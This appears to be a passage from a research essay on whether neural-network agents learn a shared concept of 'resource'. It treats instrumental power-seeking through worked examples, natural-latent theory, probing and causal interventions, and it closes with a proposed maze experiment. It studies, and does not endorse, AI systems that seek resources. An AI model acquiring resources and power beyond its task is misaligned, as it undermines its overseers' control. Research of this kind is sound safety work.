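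This concedes a good deal about narrow agents. If a network trained to deliver parcels turned out to have no concept of resources, Wentworth could answer that it was too narrow to need one. Harwood wrote that he found it confusing when people agreed with him that many systems don't share concepts but didn't count this as evidence against the hypothesis. Wentworth's version still predicts that narrow agents will draw their concepts from the same list instead of using endless slight variations, but not that any particular agent will have the concept "resource".

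Generality alone doesn't solve the problem either. There are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, ways to assign a wanted colour to each pixel on Harwood's board. Because no pixel affects any other, an agent that had to be ready for any of these assignments would gain nothing from summaries such as "top half" or "rim" and would have to track all 36 pixels separately.

But Harwood's game also leaves out scarcity. The cursor can visit every pixel in 35 moves and never needs more than 36 flips, so 71 steps are enough, and the agent has a million. If the game ended after 20 steps, both systems would have to choose which pixels to fix and would need to know how many steps they had left, and so would an agent with any of the other 69 billion goals. The cursor's position would matter too, because it can reach only 10 pixels within three moves from its starting corner, compared with 23 from a square at the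 centre. Steps and position both count as resources, and they would matter for nearly every goal on the board.

That is the best answer to Harwood about resources. His example shows that what agents want affects how they divide up the world, but agents that want different things could still need the same means. They wouldn't necessarily group those means together, though. A system could use one feature for the number of steps remaining and another for position. The pixels that matter to each system would also mainly be the wrongly coloured ones within its reach, and these differ between A and B.

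Another commenter suggested putting both systems on the same board. A would then have to learn about rims and middles to predict what B would do. By the same reasoning, a parcel agent that shares its building with other agents has a reason to learn what they collect, even if it has no use for those things itself.

### Habits that form first

Richard Ngo's objection to Turner's theorems concerns the order in which a network learns things. He thought a highly intelligent agent that could already make long-term plans would probably develop strong instrumental goals if it were then trained on a randomly chosen reward. But he expected a network that starts with random weights to get stuck quickly in a local optimum, where every small change makes its performance worse even though some large change would improve it. Such a network might never represent goals at all. Ngo thought even quite intelligent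 agents could remain stuck in this way in how they think about instrumental goals.

He also suggested that networks might be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to choose actions by their consequences. To follow a rule such as "never leave a key on the floor", a network needs only a feature for keys.

The learning rule in the key example from earlier shows how an early habit can block a later concept. Having the key makes an episode go 0.4 better than the agent estimated, and each update moves the weight of every active feature by a tenth of the remaining error. If a key feature and a shared resource feature are both active from the start, each ends up with a weight of 0.2. If the shared feature appears only after 50 updates, the error has already shrunk to 0.4 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.002, and the shared feature's weight grows to only half of that. The agent already predicts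 the value of keys almost perfectly, so training does almost nothing to make it use a broader feature. This roughly matches the behavior of Brown and Young's agents, in which a feature that already had value hindered others from gaining it.

The blocking lasts only while the old habits keep working. A new form of resource produces a new error that the key feature can't reduce. If new forms are rare, the network can learn another local habit for each. But if the developers replace each form after five updates, a local feature gets only 41% of the way to the right weight before its object disappears, while the weight of a shared feature keeps rising from one form to the next. This requires the shared feature to be activated when a new object appears, so the network must be able to work out quickly what an unfamiliar object does. More varied training therefore makes Ngo's outcome less likely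 but doesn't rule it out.

Ngo's objection is also weaker for the many networks that don't start reward training with random weights. Developers train language models on text first, for example, which puts them closer to the first of Ngo's two starting points, where he accepted that instrumental goals would probably develop. His objection is strongest for agents that learn everything from reward in a narrow environment, like those in the maze experiments.

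### A few groupings and nothing above them

A network could also learn a few groups of resources, which is a middle position between one feature for all resources and a separate feature for each form. Kim's emerald example suggests how this could happen. Kim would ask whether any two forms of resource are similar enough for lessons about one to hold for the other, and the answer may differ from pair to pair. The parcel agent's four forms compare as follows, assuming that the key opens one door and the agent keeps it.

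| | Coins | Key | Edit permission | Room to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does having more of the same help? | Yes | No | No | Usually |
| Does using it leave less of it? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does it help only in one particular place? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must the agent have it before it can benefit? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The key and the permission match in every row. Only the last row is the same for all four forms, and it nearly repeats the definition of a means.

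Battery charge would work like coins if the agent also had to monitor it. Both are amounts that fall with use, and both allow an action only if the agent has at least as much as the action requires. An agent that has learnt not to start a lift ride it can't pay for has learnt most of what it needs to avoid starting a walk that would drain its battery. A single feature comparing what the agent has with what the next action requires could serve both. That feature would be useless for permissions, because opening a lock requires the right key, however many wrong ones the agent has.

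The input format supports the same conclusion. Coins and battery charge would probably both reach the network as numbers in a list, so the network could process them in similar ways from the first layer on. A number and a line of text don't share a format in this way.

These groups depend on the environment, though. In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key, so keys behave like coins in the first two rows of the table but still open things. If the building had a shop that sold permissions, coins would also give access. It may be more accurate to think of overlapping features, such as "runs out" and "opens something", and an object could activate one, both or neither. A network trained in a different environment would learn a different set of features.

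There is little reason to expect an agent to learn a feature for resources in general, on top of these groups, if it trains on a fixed set of objects and can read its task at the start. Such an agent sometimes has to choose between groups, for example when it has time to fetch either a coin or a key, but it can already compare them using its value estimate. A general feature would help only if the agent often had to prepare for tasks it didn't yet know, or to deal with useful things that fitted none of its groups.

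## Whether "resource" passes a formal test of naturalness

The arguments so far don't define "natural" precisely enough to test whether "resource" qualifies. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) provide a formal test in *Natural Latents*, though they didn't have resources in mind. They ask when an agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into those of another agent that makes the same predictions but may use different concepts. Their test applies to latents, which are variables that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

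### Redundancy and mediation

A natural latent meets two conditions, which Wentworth and Lorell call redundancy and mediation. Redundancy means that the latent can be worked out from any single observation. In a closed container of gas that has settled to an even temperature, for example, the temperature is the latent, and measuring any small chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of it. Mediation means that the latent accounts for everything the observations have in common. Someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing about the molecules in one chunk from the positions and speeds of the molecules in a distant chunk.

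In symbols, let X₁ and X₂ be two observations and Λ the latent. Redundancy requires two functions such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂),

and mediation requires that

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Most interesting cases meet the conditions only approximately, so each condition has an error, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The redundancy error for X₁ is H(Λ | X₁), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁, and the error for X₂ is defined the same way. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other when Λ is known.

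A variable can easily meet one condition without the other. The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, but it isn't redundant, because a single roll reveals very little about it. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant, because any small patch of the frame reveals it, but it doesn't mediate between the patches, because they also share other things, such as the lighting. Wentworth and Lorell solve the problem with the die by treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500. Each batch gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is close to being a natural latent between the batches.

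### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ meets the redundancy condition, any variable M that mediates between the same observations must determine Λ. X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, so they share all the information in Λ. Because M mediates between them, it must contain all the information they share, including Λ.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest possible mediator. Any other latent that accounts for the same dependence determines the natural latent, so it contains at least as much information. If two latents are both natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in how they label the same information.

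The theorem also covers approximate cases:

H(Λ | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where the two terms on the right are the errors in M's mediation and in Λ's redundancy. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch leaves on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. By the theorem, the coin's bias settles the result to within about 0.12 bits.

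Translation is guaranteed only for natural latents. Another agent could use X₁ itself as its latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. A latent is therefore guaranteed to translate into that agent's concepts only if it can be recovered from X₁ alone. An agent could also use X₂, so the latent must be recoverable from X₂ alone as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

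There is also a shortcut for finding exact natural latents, because one exists only if some quantity computed from X₁ is certain to equal some quantity computed from X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once that quantity is known.

### Coins and keys at one moment

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their conditions to resources. The application that follows is new, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the parcel agent's number of coins, X₁, varies independently of its number of keys, X₂. A natural latent would have to be readable from either number alone, so the two readings would always have to agree. If each reading is "high" with probability p, both are high with probability p², because they are independent. Since they always agree, p² must equal p, which happens only when p is 0 or 1. The only variable that passes is therefore a constant, which carries no information.

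The total number of coins and keys fails both conditions. It can't be determined from the number of coins alone, and knowing it makes the previously independent counts of coins and keys dependent, since an agent with 3 coins and a total of 4 must have 1 key. If "resource" means something that coins and keys have in common at a given moment, the word doesn't refer to anything in this environment.

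In practice the two stocks would probably rise and fall together, because an agent that has been doing well is likely to have plenty of both. Suppose that past success has two equally likely levels, that each stock matches it 90% of the time, and that nothing else connects the stocks. Past success then mediates exactly, but it isn't fully redundant. After seeing one stock, the remaining uncertainty about past success is

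−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

out of the 1 bit there was to begin with. The theorem doubles this figure, so another learner's latent could leave up to 0.94 bits uncertain, which is hardly a guarantee at all. If the stocks match past success 99% of the time, the uncertainty falls to about 0.08 bits and the bound to about 0.16.

Batching helps here, as it did with the die. Suppose coins and keys form one observation, permissions and room to move form the other, and each of the four matches past success 90% of the time. Seeing one pair then leaves about 0.26 bits of uncertainty about past success. With three forms in each group, this falls to about 0.14 bits. With enough forms, a common cause can come close to passing the test even when each form is an unreliable sign of it.

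However, the variable that comes close is past success rather than resources. A counter of completed deliveries would match past success at least as well as the coins do, even though the agent can't use it to buy or open anything. If a developer gives a key to an agent that has been failing all week, the agent's resources increase without any change in its past success. The latent would help an agent guess a stock it can't see, but the parcel agent can see all four.

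### The same stocks at two times

The result changes when the two observations are the agent's holdings at different times. Let X₁ be its coins and keys in the morning and X₂ those it has in the evening. Suppose a shop swaps one coin for one key in either direction, and the agent gains or loses nothing else during the day. It swaps so often that by evening every way of splitting its total between coins and keys is equally likely. An agent that starts with 3 coins and 1 key could end with any of the five splits of 4, and so could an agent that starts with 4 keys.

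In this case the total passes the test exactly. The holdings add up to the same number in the morning and in the evening, and once you know that number, knowing the morning's split doesn't help you predict the evening's. Wentworth and Lorell give a general version of this for Markov chains, which are processes where the next state depends only on the present one. If one part of the state stays fixed while the rest gets thoroughly mixed, the fixed part should be an approximate natural latent between the start and the end.

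How long is long enough depends on how often the agent trades. Suppose its holdings total 4, all five splits are equally likely at the start, and each day it has a 50% chance of visiting the shop and mixing its holdings. The original split then carries about 0.55 bits of information about the current one after one day and about 0.04 bits after three.

If the shop is closed, the agent has the same coins and keys in the evening as in the morning. The total can still be read at both times, but it no longer mediates between them. Among agents with a total of 4, those that start with 3 coins and 1 key are certain to end with 3 coins and 1 key, so the morning counts still help predict the evening counts even when the total is known. The natural latent is now the pair of counts.

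A shop that buys keys but doesn't sell them falls in between. An agent that starts with 4 coins has to end with 4 coins, whereas one that starts with 4 keys could end with any split. The total therefore fails, because the morning's split helps predict the evening's even when the total is known. The pair of counts also fails, because the evening's holdings don't reveal the morning's. No other variable passes either. A variable that can be read at both times must have the same value for all five splits that 4 keys could turn into, so it can't distinguish between agents with the same total and fails for the same reason the total does.

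The table compares the three arrangements for an agent that has a total of 4, with all five splits equally likely in the morning. In the one-way case, the agent sells a random number of its keys, from none to all of them.

| Arrangement | Shared information that the total misses | What passes exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Free exchange | 0 bits | The total |
| One-way exchange | 0.56 bits | Nothing |
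| No exchange | 2.32 bits | The pair of counts |

As an exception, the total passes under one-way exchange if the agent always sells every key by evening, because the agent then has only coins left and their number equals the total.

### How far exchange reaches

These cases support the earlier point that exchange at a fixed rate turns separate stocks, such as ore and gas, into one variable. Fees, earnings and spending weaken the result, because the evening's holdings are then only a rough guide to the morning's total.

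Permissions are harder to exchange than keys. An agent that sells a key no longer has it, but an agent with permission to edit the schedule can give itself better-paid deliveries, earn more coins and still have the permission. No total stays fixed, and predicting the agent's coins next week requires knowing both how many it has now and whether it can edit the schedule. Exchange between money and permissions also often runs in one direction or not at all. People can sometimes buy permissions, such as a licence or a subscription, but an office worker usually can't legitimately sell a colleague access to the payroll system.

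An agent can't store open floor or hand it to someone else, and the floor around it soon changes. A more lasting condition, such as whether the agent is confined to one wing of the building, could pass the test over time, but it would be a separate variable from coins. A coin might pay for a lift ride out of the wing, but the agent couldn't get the coin back by returning.

So if the building had a shop, the test would merge coins and keys but keep the edit permission and confinement as separate variables. This is close to the middle position, that a network learns a few groups of resources. The test would merge much more for an agent with a bank account and internet access, since the agent could buy computing time, software and other people's work, and resell some of what it bought.

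In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth said that people would keep getting confused when they used a word with no natural abstraction behind it, because no two of them would have quite the same concept. People seem to discuss resources without much confusion, which is some evidence that the concept is natural. But the word may seem natural to them partly because they have spent their lives in an economy where most things have a price. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about a learner that has never bought anything.

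The test doesn't measure usefulness. Suppose the agent also had red and blue buttons that were freely exchangeable for one another but added nothing to its POWER. The total number of buttons would pass the test exactly as the total of coins and keys does. Passing shows that several stocks behave as one variable, but showing that anyone would want more of it takes a separate argument.

### The choice of variables

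The answer depended on whether the test compared coins with keys or morning with evening. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, had already pointed out this weakness in Wentworth's earlier definitions, all of which require someone to divide the world into variables first. In their example, two particles on a line are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones, so you can tell from either particle's position which side the other is on. But you can also describe the system by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, and they argue that neither of these numbers gives any information about the other. Physicists use both descriptions, and it is unclear which one is right.

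The parcel agent's stocks can lose their common factor in the same way. When coins and keys each match past success 90% of the time, they match each other 82% of the time. If we replace the level of keys with a variable for whether the keys match the coins, no information is lost, because the coins and the new variable together determine the keys. But the new variable is "yes" with a probability of 82% whether the agent has many coins or few. It is therefore independent of the coins, and only a constant passes the test.

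Wentworth replied that the world comes with a strongly preferred way of dividing it up, because things directly affect only what is near them. He wrote that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five patches of space that are far apart, and that an agent's senses wouldn't normally mix them either. He thought the remaining freedom in how to describe each patch made no difference to the abstractions. One of the critics objected that describing a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems perfectly reasonable, even though it mixes all of them together, and that a long series of local changes can add up to a global one.

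For the parcel agent, Wentworth's answer rules out the odd variable, because coins reach the network as a number in one slot and keys as pixels somewhere else, and no input reports whether they match. But his answer doesn't settle whether to divide the agent's holdings by form or by time, since both divisions respect the layout of the inputs. Dividing by time shows what an agent needs to track to predict its later holdings, while dividing by form shows what an agent that knows some resources could recognise in one it has never met. The division by form matters more for the worry about AI systems that seek resources of every kind, but there the test found only a constant or a stand-in for past success.

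Exchange can also help with new forms. If the agent sees someone swap a strange token for two coins, it can add the token to its total without finding out what else the token does. It can't do this with the first permission it comes across if nobody in the building trades permissions.

In their 2025 version, Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that the two agents agree on some way of breaking up what they observe. Sam Eisenstat's newer theory of concepts, condensation, starts from a similar assumption. According to *condensation and relevance*, Eisenstat assumes that agents agree about a few "given variables", such as the readings of scientific instruments, and tries to show that they will then also share many abstract concepts.

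Chan, Lang and Jenner had other objections, and Wentworth accepted several of them. They pointed out that the theorems of the time dealt with infinite distances, whereas most useful abstractions matter only over a limited range. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Similarly, the number of coins an agent has this morning may determine what it can buy tonight but have no effect a year from now. Wentworth agreed, and said that finite cases had turned out to be harder than he expected. The error bounds in *Natural Latents* partly meet this objection. Wentworth also conceded that he had been overexcited when he wrote that the existence of small summaries for most physical systems was more or less proven.

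Chan, Lang and Jenner noted another gap, which is that the mathematics defines all of the shared information at once and doesn't divide it into separate concepts. A gear has a speed and a temperature, and the theorems give no reason to prefer these two numbers over two mixtures of them. Likewise, for the parcel agent when the shop is closed, the counts of coins and keys pass the test, but so do their total and difference, because each pair determines the other. This matters a good deal for resources because a network that used the total and difference would have a feature that responds to both coins and keys, while a network that used the two counts would not, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

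The test may also be wrong for a concept like this. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth distinguished physical abstractions, such as "water bottle", from mathematical ones, such as "agency" or "information". He admitted that his framework, which depends on probabilities, can't yet handle some mathematical abstractions, such as groups in algebra. Since "resource" names a role, as Zimmermann argued, it may belong with agency. If so, the failure of "resource" across forms may show a limit of the framework rather than a fault in the concept. But natural latents still wouldn't be evidence that networks will learn the concept.

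### From agents that agree to networks in training

Even in the most favourable case, with free exchange and an exact natural latent, the theorem doesn't imply that a trained network will have a feature for the total. It applies to two ideal reasoners who make the same predictions about the two observations, though they may disagree about other things, and whose latents each account for all the dependence between those observations. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve its performance, guarantees neither condition. A network trained on reward may never predict its evening holdings at all, and, as *Abstractions are not Natural* argues, what a system needs to keep track of depends partly on its goals.

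The theorem is also compatible with a network that has only local features. Suppose one feature in the parcel agent's network stores the number of coins and another stores the number of keys. Together these features mediate between morning and evening and determine the total, as the theorem requires, but the network doesn't have to add them up. The theorem guarantees that an observer could calculate the total from what the network stores, but not that the network has a single feature for the total to which learned value could attach.

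Chan, Lang and Jenner make the more general point that results about information don't cover how a system represents it. Their example is a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. Wentworth fully agreed with this criticism and said he had mainly been working on representation for the past month.

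He had made a similar point himself in the interview. Good performance alone doesn't lead to natural abstractions, because an agent could behave optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs, with "total noise in the middle". He expected the extra structure to come from strategies that still work when the data change a little, or from solutions that occupy a broad region of the space of possible weights, which training is more likely to find.

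*Natural Latents* gives two intuitive reasons why learners might converge anyway, though it says this "wasn't the main focus". A system that has to pass its predictions through a channel with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest variable sufficient for making them, and a natural latent is the smallest mediator. A system with unreliable inputs will tend to track whatever it can read from several of them.

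The first reason applies well to the building with the free shop. Storing the exact split of a total of 4 takes up to 2.32 bits and doesn't improve predictions of the evening's holdings, so a network short of capacity should drop the split and keep the total. But a large network has room for two small numbers. It may also need the split for other predictions, such as what happens when the agent is at the storeroom door and the shop is three floors down. The second reason gives less support to a feature for the total, because the agent can't read its total from coins or keys alone.

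In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote that no theorems yet showed that training or natural selection would produce shared abstractions. Wentworth likewise said in the interview that his mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge. A later reviewer of the critique thought the missing piece was learning theory, the study of what a learner can pick up from limited data and computation. Proving that networks will learn a feature for resources would require answering learning-theory questions, such as how many swaps the parcel agent must see before a feature for the total is worth having.

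The evidence on whether separately trained networks converge on similar representations is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell point out that researchers can often merge such networks or graft parts of one onto another, which suggests that they represent things similarly. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite an experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda on networks that learnt to combine the elements of mathematical groups. Different networks learnt different representations, and in different orders, even when the architecture and the order of the training data were the same.

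## How to tell one shared feature from many local ones

Two networks can make exactly the same predictions throughout training even if only one has a shared feature for resources. Researchers can't tell them apart by their scores on the training tasks, so they have to test the networks on new inputs or examine their internals.

### Same training error, different features

Suppose the parcel agent's key opens a storeroom with two deliveries waiting in it, and a coin pays for a lift ride to one more. Each delivery earns a reward of 1, and we can ignore discounting. One network, the list network, learns a separate weight for each object:

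V = 2 × (has the key) + 1 × (has a coin).

Another, the reach network, first computes n, the number of deliveries the agent can now reach. It assigns each delivery a value of 1, so V = n.

| What the agent has | List network | Reach network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A coin | 1 | 1 |
| The key | 2 | 2 |
| The key and a coin | 3 | 3 |
| A pass, if the network can't tell what it does | 0 | 0 |
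| A pass, if the network can tell what it does | 0 | 3 |

The first four rows cover every situation in training. The two networks make the same predictions in all of them, so they have the same training error whatever rewards the agent receives.

The agent then finds a pass that opens three other doors, with one delivery behind each. The list network assigns the pass no value because it has no weight for it. The reach network assigns it a value of 3, but only if the network's input shows what the pass does, for example if the floor map shows the three doors as open whenever the agent holds the pass. If the pass appears only as a green square in the corner of the picture, the reach network assigns it no value either.

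Even if the list network learned to predict which doors the pass will open, and used that to plan a route, its value estimate would still depend only on keys and coins. Learned value therefore carries over to a new form of resource only if the network has both a shared feature and a way to map the new resource onto it. An agent that ignores the pass may lack either one, so experimenters should first check that it can predict what the pass does.

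An agent could also go for the pass just because it looks like a key. Brown and Young's maze agents chose new objects largely by shape, so the pass should be shaped differently.

### Leaving one form out

A linear probe is the usual tool for looking inside. A researcher runs the agent through several thousand situations, records the activity of one layer in each, and labels each situation, for example by whether the agent has a useful resource. The probe is a weighted sum of the recorded activity,

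ŷ = w·a + b,

where a is the list of activities, w a list of weights and b a constant. The researcher chooses w and b to bring ŷ as close as possible to the labels, and then checks the probe on fresh situations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its shortcomings.

The probe has to stay simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, researchers can match any algorithm to any network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Its experiments found nearly perfect matches even in networks with random weights.

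But a simple probe can't distinguish the list network from the reach network either. The list network has one feature for the key and another for coins, and the probe can take a weighted sum of them. It would therefore recover the agent's total reach perfectly, even though the list network never computes that total.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used a stricter test, cross-condition generalization. They trained a decoder, which can be the same kind of weighted sum, on some conditions and tested it on others. One of their artificial networks classified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as large (greater than 4) or small. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and a linear decoder could learn every one of them almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer. Only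 the decoders for odd/even and large/small also worked on digits left out of their training.

For resources, the conditions are the four forms a resource can take: coins, keys, permissions and room to move. Suppose the network has a separate unit for each form, which is 1 when the parcel agent has that form and 0 otherwise. A probe trained on coins, keys and permissions gives a weight of 1 to each of their units and 0 to the unit for room to move. When a researcher tests the probe on room to move, its output stays at 0, so it always predicts "no resource" and is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

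If we add a fifth unit that goes from 0 to 1 with any of the four forms, many sets of weights fit the training cases equally well. A method that penalizes large weights will give the shared unit a weight of 3/4 and each of the three local units 1/4. When the agent has room to move, the form left out of training, the probe outputs 3/4, which is closer to 1 than to 0 and so counts as correct. Training on only one form would have given 1/2, halfway between the two answers, so the test needs several forms in training.

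*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) ran this kind of test on another general concept, truth. It trained probes to tell a language model's correct answers from its wrong ones on seven sets of questions. Most of the probes did badly on the other sets, and training a probe on every set except the one it was tested on didn't fix this. But the probes for three sets of factual questions worked on one another's questions, while those for biology and mathematics did not transfer well. If resources turned out like this, the network would represent a few groups of resources but have no general feature covering them all.

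A probe's results can also depend on which layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In some early layers, the probes classified almost all the plain statements correctly but labeled almost all the negated ones the wrong way round, calling true statements false and false ones true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. A resource probe could make a similar error if it read the size of the numbers in the input. It would mistake more room for less, because open floor appears as zeros.

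Whether a test finds a shared feature can also depend on when it is run. Bernardi and colleagues recorded from monkeys that had to work out which of two sets of rules applied. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, just before a picture appeared, a decoder for the rule set also worked on conditions left out of its training. Just after the picture appeared, a decoder could read the rule set with about 90% accuracy, but it did no better than chance on left-out conditions. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a change over the course of learning. At first, cells that distinguished two contexts with one pair of colours tended not to do so with another pair, but by the end they did. A single failed test in one layer, at one moment or early in training is therefore weak evidence that a network has no shared feature.

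### Expected reward can pass for a resource

Success on the left-out form can also be misleading. A value network's output rises with all four forms, as the fifth unit does in the example, so the list network would pass the cross-condition test near its output even though it has only separate weights for separate objects.

Language models usually have no output that estimates expected reward, but they may still carry that information internally. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) used temporal-difference learning to train a probe that reads expected reward from a model's internal activity. This method moves each prediction toward the next one, and the last prediction toward the reward the model actually receives. Researchers could use a similar probe to measure expected reward, which is the quantity they need to rule out.

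Researchers can rule out expected reward as the explanation by comparing situations that have the same expected reward but different resources. Suppose the parcel agent's next delivery is equally likely to go to any of four rooms, and the agent hasn't yet received the destination.

| Rooms the agent can reach | Pay for the delivery | Expected reward | Expected reward minus half the pay |
|---|---|---|---|
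| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

The two middle rows have the same expected reward, so a probe that reads only expected reward would give the same result for both. The researchers should match the network's own reward estimates as well as the true averages, because the probe reads what the network computes, including its mistakes.

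Matching on expected reward creates a new problem, because the agent with more options must then be worse off in some other way. Here it gets less pay, so a probe that seems to detect resources might be detecting low pay. Researchers can check this by changing the pay while keeping the agent's options fixed. If the probe detects resources, its output should stay the same.

But the last column of the table shows how a probe could pass this check too. The expected reward minus half the pay is positive whenever the agent can reach three rooms and negative whenever it can reach one. A probe could compute this difference from two features that aren't specific to resources, and it would work for every form.

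Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to measure how much of a probe's success such shortcuts explain. He compares each score with a floor, which is how well simple information already predicts the quantity, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. The useful figure is

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For a resource probe, the floor should include expected reward and pay. Suppose the probe explains 60% of the variation in the agent's options and the ceiling is 90%. If expected reward and pay already explain 50%, the network's activity adds only a quarter of the remaining variation below the ceiling. If they explain only 10%, the network's activity adds about 63% of the remainder. When Garg applied floors to four well-known studies of language models, some claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained others.

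In the table, the baseline score already equals the maximum score, so no probe could show anything. Researchers would need more varied situations, with different numbers of rooms, different delays and some risk of failure, so that no simple sum gives the answer. Even then, a good probe score would show only that the information is in the network.

### Changing the feature and watching the agent

A network may never use the information that a probe finds, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this in networks that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, they could read the count accurately from the parts that represent the objects, but changing those parts had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, changing the corresponding parts strongly affected the answer, even though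 the count was hard to read from them.

An intervention tests for an effect directly. The researcher takes a direction v in the network's activity, of length 1, and replaces the activity along it with the activity from another situation:

a′ = a + (v·a_source − v·a)v.

Everything at right angles to v stays the same. The network then continues from a′, and the researcher checks whether its behaviour changes as it should.

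Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with birth years in Llama-2-7B, an older language model. They took the activity for someone born in the 1920s, replaced its component along one direction with the component from someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the model's prediction moved toward the 1980s. With the direction from an ordinary probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights read birth years less accurately, but its direction cut the error to 7.1. A direction they trained specifically to change the model's answer did only slightly better, at 6.4.

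The fault lies in how an ordinary probe sets its weights. If we divide the activity into uncorrelated directions, the weight on each one is

w = covariance with the label / (variance + penalty),

where an ordinary probe has a penalty of 0. Take a direction that hardly varies and that the network ignores, with a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Its weight is 10. A direction that the network does use, with a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1, gets a weight of only 0.5. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.48. Testing on fresh data doesn't always expose the problem. In a small network that Emneby and colleagues also studied, the ordinary probe was about ten times as accurate as the penalised one on fresh data and still had almost no effect on the output. They recommend choosing the penalty by how well the intervention works, not by how well the probe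 reads the quantity.

A failed intervention doesn't prove the network ignores the information, because one direction may not capture all of it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training (2026)* reports that probes were informative in both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, but editing a single direction had the intended effect only in Chameleon. Editing several directions at once didn't have a selective effect in BAGEL either, which suggests the information was mixed up with the model's general abilities.

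A successful intervention can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often put a network into states that never arise naturally. This can happen even when every value comes from a real case. If the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Sometimes the difference is harmless, but it can also switch on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use and produce the behaviour the researcher hoped for.

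Comparisons with random edits help show that an effect is specific. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used probe directions to push its Sokoban agent onto the longer of two routes. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of cases, compared with about 28% for random directions of similar size. The agent solved the puzzle by the new route, so the edit changed its plan without breaking the network.

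### An experiment to separate the three positions

A decisive experiment would apply the intervention to a form of resource that was not used to find the direction. The version of Keys and Chests in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* would be a convenient starting point because experimenters can set the walls of each 13-by-13 maze and place up to ten keys and ten chests. Experimenters would add coins, permissions and open halls, and give the agent some free time before it learns what its next task is, so it has a reason to keep options available. They should also train the network to predict its next input, so it can learn what an object does when there is no reward.

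After this training, the experimenters introduce the new pass that opens three doors and a new helper robot that carries parcels when asked, both in episodes without reward. During these episodes, they train only the network's predictions and freeze the weights that turn features into values and actions. If the network then can't predict what the pass or the robot will do, the experimenters can't tell whether it has a shared feature.

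The rest of the experiment has three steps.

1. **Measure what the agent prefers.** Brown and Young placed each agent in 100 mazes with the same pair of objects and counted which object it reached first. Here, each pair would be something useful and a useless doorstop. For room to move, the agent would choose between an open hall and a closet.
2. **Find a direction without the form under test.** To test coins, for example, the experimenters train a penalised probe on keys, permissions and room to move, using situations matched on expected reward. They then check whether it can also recognise useful coins. For the pass and the robot, they train the probe on all four original forms.
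3. **Edit and measure again.** The experimenters replace the activity along that direction with the activity from a matched situation in which the agent lacks the resource, and repeat the choices.

In the earlier example with five units, removing the direction found from three forms would reduce the shared unit from 1 to 1/4 when the agent had the fourth form, without changing that form's own unit. If there were no shared unit, the edit would change nothing for the fourth form. The three positions therefore predict different changes in how often the agent chooses each useful thing over the doorstop. The middle column assumes the network has one feature for things the agent spends, one for access and one for room.

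| Form under test | One shared feature | A few groups | A separate feature for each form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Preference falls | No change | No change |
| Key | Preference falls | Preference falls | No change |
| Edit permission | Preference falls | Preference falls | No change |
| Room to move | Preference falls | No change | No change |
| Pass | Preferred before the edit, less so after | Preferred before the edit, less so after | Never preferred |
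| Helper robot | Preferred before the edit, less so after | Never preferred | Never preferred |

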